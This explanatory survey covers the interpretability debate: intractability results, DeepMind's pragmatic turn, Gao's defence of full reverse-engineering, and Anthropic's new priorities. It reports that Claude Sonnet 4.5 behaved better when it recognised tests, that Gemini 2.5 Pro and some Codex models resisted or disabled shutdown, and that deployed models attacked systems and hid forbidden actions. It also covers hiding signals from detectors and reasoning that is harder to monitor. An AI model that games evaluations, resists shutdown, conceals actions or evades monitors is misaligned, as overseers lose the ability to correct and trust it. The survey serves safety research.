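| Which circuit is the smallest? | Intractable in the worst case |
| Does this circuit match the model on every possible input? | Intractable in the worst case |

These intractability results apply to the worst case. Theorists typically prove them by constructing networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training may never produce anything similar. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling problems that are intractable in the same sense, because real timetables have structure that an algorithm can exploit. The theorems therefore don't show that circuits in trained networks are impossible to find, and they don't cover whether people could understand those circuits.

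The theorems rule out a method that is fast, exact and guaranteed to work on every network. Anyone who claims such a guarantee for a trained model has to show what makes that model easier than the worst case, and so far nobody has done this for large language models. This matters most for claims that something is absent. Researchers can show that a circuit exists by finding it, but to show that a model has no circuit for deception, they would have to rule out every possible one.

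### Google DeepMind turns to practical tasks

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team included people who had done some of the best-known work on circuits, among them Nanda, Conmy and Chughtai. Robert Wiblin, who had interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

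One reason the DeepMind team gave was that models had begun to show behaviours worth studying for their own sake, such as scheming and recognising when they were being tested. The team was also disappointed by progress on reverse-engineering. Dictionaries still made large errors, self-repair made ablation results hard to interpret, and models trained to be readable were too expensive to build at full scale. Models also increasingly used long chains of reasoning and outside tools, which are much harder to trace than the prediction of a single next token.

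The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but little on the rules of thumb. The team is willing to leave the rules of thumb unexplained, although Hendrycks and Hiscott would object that many of the unusual cases are found there.

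Its leading example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to make the model less aware of being tested:

- steering vector = activations on one prompt − activations on a contrasting prompt
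- steered activations = original activations − strength × steering vector

When researchers partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A single pair of prompts was enough to find the vector, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the vector did. None of this required knowing how the model recognised a test or how that recognition changed its answer.

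Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened. Tracing a circuit from the signs that the model is being tested to its choice of action would be a more direct way to find out.

### Success on proxy tasks

The DeepMind team now judges its research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. Success on a good proxy task should make researchers more confident of progress on the real problem. In one such task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. In another, researchers predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, then test the prediction.

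The team adopted this standard partly because of its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce their errors without knowing how small the errors had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. Practical tests then gave clearer, mostly negative results. The team accepts that proxies can mislead too. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a test but miss every lie that the model doesn't announce.

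It also recommends starting with the simplest method. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving mathematics problems that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Researchers at Palisade later found that some Codex models still resisted occasionally.

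Circuits can still be worth using under this approach. The team says attribution graphs should be a standard tool where researchers already have the transcoders to make them, but it rejects treating a more exact reconstruction as success in itself.

One reader replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the great discoveries would have failed such a test, because neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be used for. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. It expects too many to do so, because the work appeals to them. Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, since people remember the open-ended projects that succeeded.

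### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on sparse models, published a defence of full reverse-engineering within days, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture may be wrong. Gao likens understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao expects this understanding to help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming.

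Gao's other main argument is that future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and developers have a better chance of predicting when a safety method will stop working if they know why it works. If they don't know why a steering vector works, for example, it may fail without warning.

Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks a measure of progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with a simulation based on its description, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao concludes that these versions leave plenty of room to measure improvement, but that researchers have little incentive to use them because the results would look worse than earlier ones.

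As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect-object circuit of 2022 with the sparse circuits of 2025. The heads in the older circuit have 1,664 channels in total, while the newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer circuits, because OpenAI trained new models to be readable, whereas the 2022 circuit was found in an existing model, GPT-2 small. Gao acknowledges this, and also that neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao proposes a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as the next goal.

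A reader of Gao's post questioned whether "full understanding" is a coherent goal, since nobody could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Someone could look up only the details needed for one question, but to be certain of the answer they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The reader thought it more realistic to accept a less certain answer, but saw little difference between that and the pragmatic approach.

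Another reader gave a better reason to keep both approaches. A model trained to avoid setting off a detector may learn to hide the signal while keeping the behaviour. Developers who understood the mechanism might be able to correct the cause, and might be harder to fool.

The company Goodfire takes the most optimistic position. Its *On optimism for interpretability* argues that engineers can build frontier systems that people understand, and that the uncertainty is whether they can do so before superintelligent models are widely deployed. Circuit research has already had some practical use. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. This improved the design of those models but did not make any particular model safer.

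### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at other levels of detail.

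Models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens part of DeepMind's case for simple methods. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough in the shutdown experiment because that reasoning showed the relevant confusion.

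Another reason is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, since alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

Some of the tools for this work don't produce circuits. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic improved in October 2026, uses average gradients to translate a model's activations at a middle layer into a list of concepts. It applies one linear map per layer, so it is far simpler than an attribution graph. It can reveal an intermediate step that never appears in the model's output, but it doesn't show which concepts produced the others.

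Circuits can show how one concept influences another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer, a list of concepts might have included both that answer and the cosine, but only the attribution graph showed that the answer had influenced the cosine. Most prompts don't yield a useful graph, though, and reading one is slow. These limits may be acceptable when investigating a serious incident, but not when monitoring millions of conversations.

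Neither the DeepMind team nor Gao gives an example of a circuit that changed a decision about whether or how to release a model. The Sonnet 4.5 audit comes closest to such a decision, but it relied on steering. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used a circuit to correct a biased classifier, but this was a laboratory demonstration on a small model.
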